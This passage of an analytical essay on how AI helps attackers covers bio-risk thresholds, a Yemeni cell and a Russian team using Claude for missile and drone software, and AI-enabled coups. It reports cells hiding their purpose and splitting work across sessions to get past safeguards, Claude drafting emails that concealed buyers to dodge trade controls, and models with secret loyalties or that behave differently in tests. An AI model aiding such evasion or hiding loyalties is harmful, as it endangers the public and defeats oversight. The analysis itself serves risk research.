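Anthropic had changed the CB-2 wording two weeks earlier, on 26 May. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a policy-tracking site, reports that the old version focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and that Anthropic called the change a clarification. If it describes the old wording correctly, Mythos 5 came closer to the old threshold than to the new one, and may have crossed the old one. The practical effect was limited, because Anthropic put extra biological filters on Fable 5 anyway and restricted Mythos 5 to vetted users. But Anthropic also said that a determined state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model, for instance by stealing it, though it didn't think states were making this a priority.

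Later judgements also depend on who is using the model. Anthropic considered the uplift from Claude Sonnet 5 limited for people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, which leaves open how much it helps people who could. Anthropic placed Opus 5, which drafted the grant application in an hour, above CB-1 but below CB-2, and reached the same conclusion about the newer Mythos 5.1. In an outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, MCNAIR points out that this conclusion depends heavily on tests with human participants. Such tests are a sensible way to study teams of people and AI, but they are slow and usually small, and with only six teams, one unusually good biologist can change the result.

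OpenAI's cyber threshold leaves out almost all of the human contribution. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, one way a model can meet it is by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra has reached the Critical level. A model that needed an experienced hacker to guide it would not reach that level, even if the two could do just as much damage. California's law has a similar gap for cyberattacks that people direct.

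None of these definitions covers how well the people can stay hidden or deal with resistance. A science graduate who has spent ten years in an armed group and one who has never broken the law both fit CB-1, although the first is much more likely to get a weapon past the police. There is also a wide gap between CB-1 and CB-2. Aum had far more money and protection than most groups of science graduates, but it lacked the expert biologists that Anthropic imagines on a CB-2 team. A model that barely helped either of Anthropic's example groups could still help a group like Aum a great deal.

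## A weapons cell in Yemen that used AI as its software engineers

AI can plan a biologist's experiments but can't carry them out. It can do more of the work on a guided missile, because software steers the missile and AI is good at writing software. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described a group in northern Yemen, which it calls GTG-87001, that used Claude for this purpose.

The group worked on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles called R2000. Mint's *Anthropic finds Claude AI-assisted missile development activity in Yemen* calls the group unidentified but notes that the Houthis operate in the area. The Houthis are an Iran-backed armed religious and political movement that seized Yemen's capital in 2014 and controls the north-west of the country. GNET's *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), an analysis from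 a research network on extremism and technology, treats the cell as Houthi. This is an inference, but it is probably right, since it's hard to see who else could test-fire rockets on land the Houthis control.

### What the cell had and what it took from Claude

According to Anthropic, the people in its weapons-development cases already had access to the hardware and knew how to work with it. The Yemeni cell also had somewhere to fire a rocket. It hid the software's purpose from Claude and Anthropic, and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole plan.

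The cell used Claude in place of software engineers. It ran several copies at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. Anthropic compares this to a lead engineer delegating work to a small team.

The reviewing copy was probably a weaker check than a second engineer would have been. Like the AI manager in Anthropic's office shop, it may have had the same blind spots as the copy it was checking.

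The work was easier to divide between the cell and Claude than it would be during a hacking attack, because no enemy was resisting while Claude wrote the code. If a session went badly, the cell could start another the next day. Apart from Claude's safeguards, the opposition came from people who might bomb the workshop or seize its supplies, and Claude didn't have to deal with them.

According to GNET, this is the first public case on this scale of a non-state armed group using a commercial coding agent instead of engineers to improve its ballistic missiles. Claude took over the engineers' roles, but there is no good evidence that it did the work as well as they would have, or that any missile improved.

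It's also uncertain whether a lack of engineers held the cell back. The Century Foundation, an American think tank that studied the Houthis' weapons supplies, reports that Iranian advisers and members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah travel to Yemen to build up Houthi capabilities. If the cell was Houthi, it may have turned to Claude because these advisers wouldn't help with its projects, in which case AI would have removed a real limit. It may also have wanted to depend less on Iran. Or it may have found Claude quicker, in which case AI would only have saved it some time.

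### A failed test and a toolkit that survived the ban

Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but enough got through for the work to continue. The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the cell's members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon, though it says its view of the wider programme was limited.

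The quick return to Claude shows an advantage the cell had over the firewall hacker, who couldn't work out why attacks had failed. The cell had people who understood rockets and could describe what the rocket had done, and an AI that could interpret the code. They also had time, because no opponent was about to lock them out. But Claude could easily have given them a wrong explanation, because a rocket can fail for reasons that don't appear in the software, such as a badly made part.

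Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the cell, but the cell had already used Claude to build a set of simulation tools that runs offline, without Claude or commercial engineering software. The cell can presumably keep trying out designs with these tools, though it would need help again when they proved inadequate.

That help could come from an open-weight model, which Anthropic can't switch off. Another of Anthropic's cases suggests that a user might easily change models. A researcher in China, whom Anthropic links to military research institutions, used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences. The researcher was already running a second model on an internal network and had connected the software to it.

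### Freelancers with a drone swarm

The group Anthropic calls GTG-27005 was a small freelance team in Russia that did civilian and military work. From mid-May 2026, it used Claude to write and test software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the team were used only for ordinary freelance work. The team said it had money from the Russian defence ministry and other state bodies, a claim Anthropic couldn't verify. Anthropic doesn't consider the team part of the Russian state.

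The team tested its software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. That went beyond a paper design but was well short of flying a swarm in combat. The Yemeni cell, by contrast, had launched something.

GNET sees the two cases as signs that groups without enough specialists are using AI to make up for the shortage. The Russian case fits this pattern less well than the Yemeni one. Anthropic describes the team as specialised and thinks it had ties to a regional university, so its members may have been able to write much of the software themselves. If so, Claude provided extra labour rather than a skill they lacked.

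Besides using AI to write the software, the team designed the drones so that a small onboard AI model could pick targets, including people, and trigger the explosion without human approval. A human pilot normally responds when a target swerves or hides. In this design, the AI would have to do that with no operator to correct it.

### What the guidance software is worth

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gives some idea of how well AI does this kind of engineering. In one test, each model wrote software to fly a simulated drone into a vehicle. The model had 12 launches, and after each one it could study the result and change its code.

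Claude Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches, and the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 hit it on 5%. When the car was moving at road speed, Opus 5's rate fell to 47% and Sonnet 5 missed every time. When the car's colour blended in with its surroundings, Opus 5 hit it on 8% of launches and no other model hit it at all. None of the models could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys parked nearby.

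The results for navigation were similar. Most models could fly a route with accurate satellite signals. When the signals cut out near the end, Opus 5 still arrived within five metres of the destination about a third of the time. When someone fed the drone false signals that slowly drifted from its true position, every model did poorly.

The models' software therefore did best when nobody was trying to defeat it. The pattern has exceptions. In a separate test, where the drone had to drop an object near a camouflaged car that zigzagged between obstacles, Claude Mythos Preview got within five metres on 53% of flights. But the general result supports the sceptic's view that AI is weaker against opposition. It also poses a problem for the reply that human operators can supply the missing skill, because an operator can't easily do that in a drone's last few seconds of flight, especially if the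 enemy is jamming the connection. Someone has to build the skill into the software beforehand. The operator can avoid part of the problem by choosing a target that can't move, such as an airport.

Where nobody resists, good software can make up for a shortage of weapons. A group would need 100 drones at Opus 5's success rate, or 1,600 at Sonnet 5's, to expect 80 hits on the parked car. The real difference might be smaller or larger, because these rates include launches while the models were still correcting their code. The cases in Anthropic's September report involved a range of models, almost all from its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines, so the help a group got may have depended heavily on which model it could access.

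Anthropic acknowledges that the tests ran entirely in simulation, with cruder images than a real camera would provide, and that they didn't measure uplift. But the models also worked alone and without the internet. Anthropic thinks a human partner could have corrected many of the mistakes that held the weaker models back, as one would expect if the reply is right. However, the partner would be contributing engineering sense rather than skill against an enemy.

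Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, hit the parked car on 15% of launches. It did much worse than Opus 5 but better than Sonnet 5, and Anthropic warns against relying on the gap with Opus 5 for safety.

### Fighters who are used to being hunted

Some of the groups in earlier cases had plenty of technical help but little experience dealing with determined enemies. An armed movement that has survived years of war already has that experience. It also has people willing to kill, which a ransomware gang may lack.

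The Houthis are a good example. The Century Foundation built a database of almost 140 seizures of cargo bound for them. When the authorities close one smuggling route, the Houthis and their Iranian backers quickly move the traffic to another. They mix weapons parts with ordinary goods, and some couriers may not know what they are carrying. The Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles, but their opponents had captured only five ballistic missile motors, all in one shipment. In 2025, the United States bombed the Houthis for about two months, then agreed to a truce that left them in control of their territory.

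Regional officials say Houthi operatives helped militias in Iraq carry out a swarm attack (Magdy, El Deeb and Abdul-Zahra, 2026). If the officials are right, a group that has weapons and engineers but little combat experience can rely on an ally's.

Unlike a cult or a terrorist cell, a group that controls territory also doesn't have to hide from the local police. A police scare made Aum Shinrikyo dismantle its weapons facilities. The Houthis are in effect the police in northern Yemen. States at war don't have to hide either, and they have far more money and their own engineers, so AI probably adds less to what they can do.

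The Houthis are still vulnerable. An Israeli air raid in 2025 killed most of their civilian government. Gornall (2026), in *How much firepower do Yemen’s Houthis still possess?*, writes that coalition strikes have since destroyed missile launchers, weapons factories and stores, but that the Houthis still have a large stock of long-range weapons. He was writing for a newspaper in Saudi Arabia, which the Houthis have been attacking, but the Century Foundation also found that they tend to recover from such losses. Gornall lists AI among the things helping them develop more sophisticated weapons, but there is little public evidence for this, since the one test we know about seems to have failed.

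### Motors, machine tools and test flights

The Century Foundation finds that the Houthis make the bodies, fuel and explosives for their missiles but still depend on Iran for designs, guidance systems and critical parts, including motors. All their advanced weapons follow Iranian designs. Even if Claude had given the cell perfect guidance software, it would have replaced only part of the guidance system, and not the designs or parts such as motors.

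The list is getting shorter, though for reasons that have little to do with AI. In 2024 and 2025, more than 80% of the items seized on their way to the Houthis were for making weapons rather than finished weapons. They included precision machine tools and welding robots. The Century Foundation thinks many Yemenis have learned a good deal about manufacturing. A group that has the machines and people who can use them is more likely to be held back by missing software, so AI may become more useful to the Houthis as their factories improve.

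AI may also help a little with getting the parts. In another of Anthropic's cases, someone who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for middlemen in China and Hong Kong who could supply European goods. Claude drafted emails that hid who would end up with the goods, and briefings that described the arrangement as a way around European trade controls. Concealing a buyer is operational security, so Claude did some of the work that the reply assigns to people. The manager still needed a distributor willing to ship the goods.

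Testing is harder to speed up. A model in Anthropic's simulation could crash a drone, change its code and immediately try again. The cell in Yemen used up a rocket with each test, and a launch may alert an enemy air force. Its offline tools can reduce the number of launches it needs, but a simulation leaves out whatever its builders didn't know about. Anthropic writes that "nothing substitutes for testing in hardware" when a system has to work reliably on a battlefield.

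### How much worse the harm could get

Conventional missile attacks can already come close to the threshold for a catastrophe used here, which is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured in one incident. UA.News' *Anthropic says Houthis used Claude to develop missiles* cites a report from the Polish outlet RMF24 that strikes on Riyadh's airport in October 2026 killed 14 people and injured more than 300. The figures are third-hand and don't show how many injuries were serious, but an attack of that size could well cross that threshold. According to the same report, nobody has established whether the Houthis used Claude in the strikes.

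The Houthis could also attack distant targets long before the Anthropic report. The Century Foundation counts more than 1,800 missile and drone strikes during the war, some on targets at least 2,000 kilometres away. The long-range missile the cell wanted to build would therefore have added little to their reach. Its main value would have been that they could make more of it themselves, leaving them with more missiles if Iran stopped supplying them.

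Deaths in the many thousands are much further off. Gornall estimates that 17 years of intermittent Houthi bombardment of Saudi Arabia killed hundreds of people. A contagious disease can keep spreading after a single release, but a missile explodes once and then someone has to build another. Better guidance could make each missile deadlier, and a swarm that needed no pilots would let a small group use more drones at once. But the group would still have to obtain every drone while its enemies bombed the places where it kept them. On present evidence, AI is more likely to make existing wars somewhat deadlier than to let a new group cause a catastrophe with conventional weapons.

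## Seizing power with AI in place of soldiers and officials

When someone sets out to seize control of a country, rivals try to block the plan in advance, troops and crowds may resist it on the day, and afterwards the new ruler has to keep millions of people obedient. The case is hypothetical, since nobody is known to have done this with AI in place of soldiers. It matters for the reply to the sceptic because the most likely plotters, such as presidents and generals, already have long experience of beating opponents.

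### Why rulers need so many people

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators need soldiers to carry out their orders, civil servants to run the government, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, which limits what a ruler can do. The researchers argue that advanced AI could do the same work without needing to be persuaded. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. AI was far short of this when they wrote.

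The most direct route they describe is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. For example, a president insists that the army's robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. Tension with a rival power leads the army to deploy the robots in a hurry, without a clear rule for what they should do if an order is illegal. The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might have AI systems build this loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on until it reached the army's systems. Or a few people might get exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's, and use it to hack the army's robots, build weapons in secret or plan a more conventional takeover.

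Other work describes similar dangers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), on companies' internal use of AI, argues that a small group with advanced AI could attempt a coup that once required many conspirators. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists loyal automated armies and bureaucracies among the ways power could become concentrated, but it refers readers to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for more, so it adds little independent support.

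The division of labour in the president's case is close to the one in the reply. The leader chooses allies, persuades officials that the robots are necessary and decides when to act. AI does the administration, the surveillance and the fighting. The AI doesn't need to be a brilliant strategist. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson said the strategy would be obvious, because a president whose robots obey only him can do whatever he wants. He expects AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding or mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically during training.

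AI can already do some of the clerical work. Forethought notes that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. The French-speaking hacktivist, working alone with Claude, built a search engine for finding political opponents, and a government with tax records and police files could do much more. But someone would still have to arrest the opponents it found.

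### Soldiers who stalled in Seoul

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, declared martial law. Yoon ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of parliament, according to *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* (Won, 2025). Lawmakers forced their way in past soldiers and police and voted to overturn the declaration. Martial law lasted six hours.

The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) reports that disobedience by lower-ranking soldiers was crucial in stopping Yoon. Some of them refused without saying so. The Korea Times (2024) reports that the head of the military's Counterintelligence Command called in more than 100 investigators to prepare to enter the election commission. A major named Choi expressed disbelief at the orders. His commander allegedly beat him, forced him onto a bus and told him to secure the commission's servers.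 When the soldiers arrived, they busied themselves with trivial activities because they thought the orders were illegal.

Many of Yoon's subordinates did cooperate. A year later, GBH's *One year on from martial law crisis* (2025) listed more than a dozen military commanders and the defence minister among those facing prosecution. Citizens as well as soldiers got in the way. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* reports that citizens blocked armoured vehicles with their bodies, and that without this delay the troops might have arrested the lawmakers before they could vote. At least a dozen members of Yoon's own party later helped to impeach him, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office. Egypt Independent reports that, 14 months after the declaration, a court convicted him of leading an insurrection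 and sentenced him to life in prison.

The events at the election commission support the claim that the need for human labour has been a check on power. A commander can't easily tell a reluctant soldier from a confused one, so stalling is a fairly safe way to refuse. Machines that obeyed Yoon would have gone straight to the servers. An automated vehicle would also do whatever its owner had programmed, even where a human driver might stop for a person standing in the road. It's much harder to say whether obedient machines would have kept Yoon in power, because soldiers, crowds and lawmakers all slowed him down at once, and he would still have had to deal with the courts and his own party.

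### Twenty soldiers or twenty copies

Automation could help a plotter even if each machine were no more obedient than a soldier. Suppose a plan needs 20 people to carry out their orders, and each is 90% likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Now suppose 20 copies of one AI model do the work, and the model is also 90% likely to obey. The copies will probably all make the same decision, so the chance that all 20 obey is close to 90%.

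The remaining 10% would be a disaster for the plotter because every copy would refuse at once. Developers train models to refuse, and Claude blocked many requests from the weapons cell in Yemen. But a leader who controls a model can retrain or replace it, which Yoon's commanders couldn't do with Major Choi.

A leader might also deceive the AI systems. Forethought expects such systems to have less context than people and to be easier to fool, for example with false information about recent events. Anthropic's shop agent accepted forged minutes of a board meeting, and a military AI system might accept a forged court ruling. The leader's enemies could try the same trick, but they would first need a way to get a message to the systems.

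The 12% figure is too pessimistic for the plotter in one respect, because soldiers don't decide independently. Each tries to work out what the others will do.

### Coups as coordination problems

In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a review of the book, Orbach (2017) explains that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana had joined the side they expected to win, whatever their politics, because they wanted to protect themselves and their soldiers. Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Singh rejects the view that the stronger side wins a coup, as in a battle, or that the more popular side does, as in an election.

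A simple formula captures the officer's decision. Let p be the officer's estimate of the chance that the coup succeeds, F the cost of having joined a coup that fails, and S the cost of having opposed one that succeeds. Joining is the safer choice when:

p × S > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + S)

If joining a failed coup is as bad for the officer as staying out of a successful one, the officer joins once success looks more likely than not. If it is four times as bad, the officer needs to be more than 80% sure of success. The officer's opinion of the government doesn't appear in the formula. Since p depends on what other officers seem to be doing, the same army could end up united behind the government or behind the plotters.

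Plotters therefore try to make the coup look as if it has already succeeded. They seize a radio station and announce that the generals support them, or they gather the generals, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. In Moscow in August 1991, opponents made a coup look as if it was failing. Orbach writes that the plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, who spread the message that officers and soldiers were deserting the coup. The plotters became almost certain that their troops wouldn't obey, and cancelled the attack on parliament.

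AI could do some of this persuading. It could draft the announcements, read officers' messages for signs of wavering, and answer rumours as they appeared. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the plotters hack an AI adviser that most of the army uses and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support.

But AI can't give a captain the authority of a general. Singh finds that coups led by senior officers succeed more often, partly because those officers can control what everyone else hears. Plotters also can't count on silencing the other side. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, rebels took over a major television station, but President Erdogan reached the public through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks.

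Orbach thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians, and notes that seven of Singh's eight detailed case studies come from Ghana. The soldiers in Seoul seem to support Orbach's criticism, since they stalled because they believed their orders were illegal. They may also have doubted that Yoon would win, and the two motives are hard to separate.

### How many robots would be enough

Loyal AI systems would support a coup whether or not it was likely to succeed, so a plotter wouldn't need to convince them that it would. Davidson told AXRP that 10% of the military's AI systems could be enough to seize power if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. Small forces have succeeded before. According to Forethought, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and only ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

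Those coups worked because most of the army stood aside, as people do when they think resistance is pointless or too dangerous. Such coups are also rare in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to defend the constitution. Plotters with a modest force of robots would therefore still have to convince the remaining soldiers that the robots would obey and that nobody else was about to resist. They could avoid this only if the robots could defeat everyone else, which would take a far more automated army.

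Armies are still a long way from replacing soldiers with AI. Forethought says today's military AI only follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for using it legally. The Russian freelancers' drone swarm, for example, had not got beyond simulation and circuit boards. Holding a capital city also requires machines that can guard a ministry or clear a street without causing a massacre that turns the public against the new ruler.

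Forethought replies that competition between countries will push armies to automate, perhaps too quickly to build in safeguards. That forecast is plausible but unproven. Davidson also concedes that an army may come to use hundreds of different AI systems, and that a company might find it very hard to make them all secretly loyal.

### Governing without the governed

Soldiers who win a coup still need a functioning country. Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that faced such widespread dissatisfaction that it eventually handed power back to a more democratic one. He thinks that sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refuse to cooperate, which would make strikes much less effective. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that governments have had to fear revolution and avoid antagonising their own security forces, and that automated forces would weaken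 both restraints.

This is the most speculative part of the argument, because it requires AI and robots that can run power stations, hospitals and farms. Partial automation might even give some workers more power. If AI could do every job at a power station except repairs, the few people who did the repairs could shut it down by staying at home.

But a ruler could become more secure without replacing everyone. Cheap surveillance could help a small police force find the organisers of a strike before it began. That needs much less advanced AI than running the whole economy, so this danger is likely to arrive earlier.

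### When the other side has AI too

Parliaments, courts and opposition parties could also use AI, for example to look for hidden loyalties or to organise resistance. Forethought agrees that a small group would struggle if everyone had equally good AI, but it expects the best systems to end up in fewer hands, because they are getting more expensive to build and a developer whose AI can improve itself might quickly pull ahead.

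Forethought also gives evidence against this. In one dataset of the most expensive models, four groups built all of the models from between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have built those since. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. Forethought considers these reasons weaker, and a plotter might need only a short lead. But so far, restricted access has been much milder than control by one person. Anthropic, for example, offers Mythos 5 to vetted users.

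Davidson's other reply is more convincing because it doesn't depend on anyone having better AI. A parliament might have a model as good as the president's, but it has no authority to install that model on the army's robots.

### Whether a leader would trust the machines

Even a president with that authority would have to believe the robots would obey him and weren't secretly pursuing their own aims. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, doubted that the head of an AI company would give up a comfortable life for a coup with a one in 20 chance of handing the world to the AI. Davidson answered that a company that had already decided to release a model would have accepted much of that risk. He conceded that real worry about it would make a company slower to push its AI into the army, and so to attempt a coup.

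Leaders may be too confident. A commenter discussing *AI-enabled coups* on the LessWrong forum argues that anyone who attempted a coup this way would make it very easy for the AI to seize power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust it and couldn't easily use people to control it.

A plotter has one new way to reduce the uncertainty. Asking a colonel whether he would support a coup is dangerous because he may report the conversation. Someone with a private copy of a military AI model could ask it the same question a thousand times. But the model might answer one way in a test and act differently when confronted with real lawmakers, and the plotter would find out only after the coup had begun.

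## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In all the recent cases, AI did technical or clerical work. The cases differ more in who dealt with the opposition.

| Case | Who met the opposition | What AI supplied | What happened on resistance | Harm reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, espionage | People dealt with Claude's safeguards, and Claude with the victims' defences | Scouting, break-ins, sorting of stolen data | Most break-ins failed, and Anthropic banned the accounts | Data theft from perhaps four organisations |
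| Firewall hacker | Almost nobody, because the hacker chose weak targets | Plans, software, live advice | The hacker moved on to easier networks | Access to more than 600 firewalls |
| GTG-20006, Russia-linked espionage | AI agents dealt with security products | Malware, phishing, sorting of stolen data | Agents rebuilt malware that products had detected | More than 300,000 identity records from one government body alone |
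| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | People extorted the victims | Exploring systems, writing code, mass theft | They put stolen data online to increase the pressure | Data from about 200 organisations in one breach |
| French-speaking hacktivist | The hacktivist, with an unclear share for Claude | Attack code, data theft, a search engine | Altered backups would have let the intruder back in | About 140,000 records with political opinions |
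| Scam compounds | Specialists, managers and friendly officials | Drafting and translating messages | Workers dropped doubters or handed victims to specialists | Billions of dollars, much of it before AI |
| North Korean remote workers | Paid helpers in the United States | Job applications, coding, office messages | The workers recruited more helpers | More than $5 million from one scheme |
| Aum Shinrikyo | The cult's leaders | Nothing | It dismantled its facilities in 1990 and attacked in 1995 | 20 deaths and thousands of injuries |
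| Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombers | Nobody stopped them in time | Answers to questions | They met no resistance before the explosions | Both attackers dead, minor injuries, a wrecked clinic |
| State-backed virus researchers | A developer who evaded bans for them | Planning, analysis, grant writing | The developer regained access within days | None known |
| Weapons cell in Yemen | The cell | Guidance software and code review | It kept offline tools after the ban | No working weapon known |
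| Coup with loyal AI (hypothetical) | The leader and a few allies | Administration, surveillance, force | Copies of one model obey or refuse together | Control of a country |

When AI dealt directly with a victim's defences, it mostly faced software and neglected systems, and seldom a person who was responding to it. There is also little evidence of human operators improvising live, although the reply to the sceptic depends most on their doing so. The clearest examples of people taking over when a target resists come from fraud.

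### Multiplying the stages

An operation has to get through several stages, and failing at any of them can end it. A simple model multiplies the chances:

chance of success = knowledge × production × secrecy × response

Knowledge is the chance that the group works out what to do, production is the chance that it makes or obtains what it needs, secrecy is the chance that it stays hidden long enough, and response is the chance that it overcomes opposition. The values in this example are invented. "Skilled" means good at secrecy and handling opposition, not at the technical work.

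| | Knowledge | Production | Secrecy | Response | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled group without AI | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Skilled group with AI | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| AI alone | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00075 |
| Novice with AI | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.003 |

AI makes the skilled group 15 times as likely to succeed, even though it doesn't improve the group's secrecy or response. The group with AI is also 100 times as likely to succeed as the same AI alone, so a sceptic who tested only the AI and found a chance of less than one in a thousand might be falsely reassured.

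The novice with AI still does worse than the skilled group without it. If the novice started with the same technical chances as the skilled group, AI would also make the novice 15 times as likely to succeed, but from a much lower base. The novice's chance of success would rise by 0.28 percentage points and the skilled group's by 7 points, 25 times as much.

These results depend heavily on the assumed values. A state with its own scientists might already have a 0.9 chance of success at each technical stage. Its overall chance would be about 20% without AI, and perfect technical help could raise it only to 25%. This illustrates the bottleneck condition, since AI adds little for a group that can already do the technical work well.

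The example also assumes that AI doesn't help with secrecy or response. If its advice raised the novice's chance at each of these stages from 0.1 to 0.3, their overall chance would rise ninefold, to 2.7%. Experts who tested Claude Mythos 5 said it gave strong help with operational security, so this assumption may already be out of date.

### Where the multiplication goes wrong

A group's efforts at one stage can affect its chances at another. Aum's secrecy hid its weapons work but also cut the group off from people who could have helped. Suppose the skilled group with AI hides more carefully, which raises its chance of success at secrecy from 0.5 to 0.8 but lowers its chance at production from 0.6 to 0.3 because its members can't talk to each other. Its overall chance of success then falls from 7.5% to 6%.

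Multiplying averages can also mislead, because some groups are good at every stage and others at none. Suppose half of all groups have a 0.9 chance at both secrecy and response, and the other half have a 0.1 chance at both. The average at each stage is 0.5, as in the example, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25. But the competent groups have a 0.81 chance of getting through both stages and the others have a 0.01 chance, so the true average is 0.41. Almost all of the danger comes from the competent groups, which the averages don't distinguish from the rest.

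Repeated attempts matter even more. If each attempt succeeds with chance p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For an even chance of at least one success, the skilled group with AI needs nine attempts, the novice with AI needs 231, and AI alone needs 924. Poor adversarial skill may hardly matter when trying passwords on firewalls, because 924 attempts are easy to make there, whereas someone building a weapon may get only one attempt.

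Attempts are also often not independent. Aum made at least nine biological attacks, but if its anthrax was harmless, another release of the same material would have failed too. An attempt can also warn the defenders and make the next one less likely to succeed.

Improvisation can help at any stage. A group that can't make one thing may change the plan so that it needs something else, and a group that learns of an investigation may attack early. One way to represent this is as a chance of recovering from failure at each stage. If the skilled group with AI could rescue 40% of its failures, its chances at the four stages would rise to 0.7, 0.76, 0.7 and 0.7, and its overall chance would rise from 7.5% to 26%. On these numbers, improvisation adds more than a perfect score at any one stage would. The model therefore understates how much an experienced operator contributes, provided that the operator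 and the AI can improvise together.

### Published models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) multiplies stages in the same way but takes its values from crime data and expert estimates. It models nine kinds of cyberattack, with estimates for each of the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a success does.

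The worked example is ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies by criminal groups of about ten people. An attack has to get through nine stages, such as breaking in, spreading through the network and encrypting files. Without AI, the most likely value for the chance of success at each stage is between 50% and 90%, and multiplying the nine values gives a 6.4% chance that the whole attack succeeds. Ten such groups, each making 200 attempts a year and doing about $0.8 million of damage per success, would cause about $102 million a year.

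The 6.4% happens to be close to the 7.5% for the skilled group with AI. A ransomware group can sustain itself on a 6.4% success rate because failed attacks don't stop it from trying again. In a year, it can fail 187 times and succeed about 13 times, and since about 30% of victims pay, it collects about four ransoms.

Murray and colleagues estimate that AI adds small gains at many stages, whereas in the invented example it transforms two stages and leaves the others alone. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five security experts with different backgrounds and estimate the effect of the best AI of late 2025. The most likely value for the chance of breaking in rose from 60% to 66%, and for the chance of spreading through the network from 65% to 70%. Multiplying the most likely values for all nine stages gives about 11%, or 1.7 times the figure without AI. This calculation is rough, because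 most likely values don't strictly combine this way, but it shows how small gains can add up.

The simulated experts believed AI could do little about the opposition. They thought that a well-segmented network would stop an intruder however good the AI was, and that whether a victim pays depends mostly on the victim's money, backups and policies.

There are good reasons to distrust the exact numbers. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect on ransomware, but only simulated experts estimated its effect on the other eight kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues could compare the two groups only on ransomware, where the humans expected a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. For the most advanced state espionage, the model showed AI reducing the risk, partly because the simulated experts thought it would hinder the attackers. But GTG-1002 was using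 Claude at around that time, so at least one state-backed group seems to have thought AI would help.

Secrecy was awkward for Murray and colleagues too. Ransomware attackers have to avoid detection at nearly every stage, so the researchers counted it within the other stages instead of as a separate one. They also left out how defenders would react to attackers' use of AI, because they thought attackers would probably adopt AI faster than defenders. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong post about the method, objected that attacks would multiply if they became very profitable and that defences would improve as losses grew. Krys, who worked on the model, agreed that its static nature was probably its biggest drawback for now.

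A fixed chance at each stage describes a lock better than a security team, which can change its defence in response to an attack. This limitation matters a great deal for the dispute with the sceptic, which is about opponents who adapt.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks, in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. Murray and colleagues' model is a simple Bayesian network. A fuller one could include how Aum's secrecy damaged its production, but someone would still have to estimate the strength of that effect, and the few known cases provide little evidence for doing so.

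### How many operations one person can run

Even if AI does its share of the work perfectly, the human share limits how many operations a group can carry out. Suppose an operation used to take 100 hours of human work, and a share h of that work has to stay human. If AI does everything else at no cost, each operation still takes 100 × h hours of an operator's time. So:

maximum increase in output per operator = 1/h

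If 20% of the work must stay human, an operator can run at most five times as many operations as before, or ten times as many if only 10% must. The same arithmetic underlies Amdahl's law, which gives the maximum speedup of a program when only part of it runs faster.

AI can also create new work for people. GTG-1002's operators had to check Claude's claims because some were false. If checking takes as long as 10% of the original work, a human share of 10% becomes 20%, and the maximum speedup falls from ten times to five.

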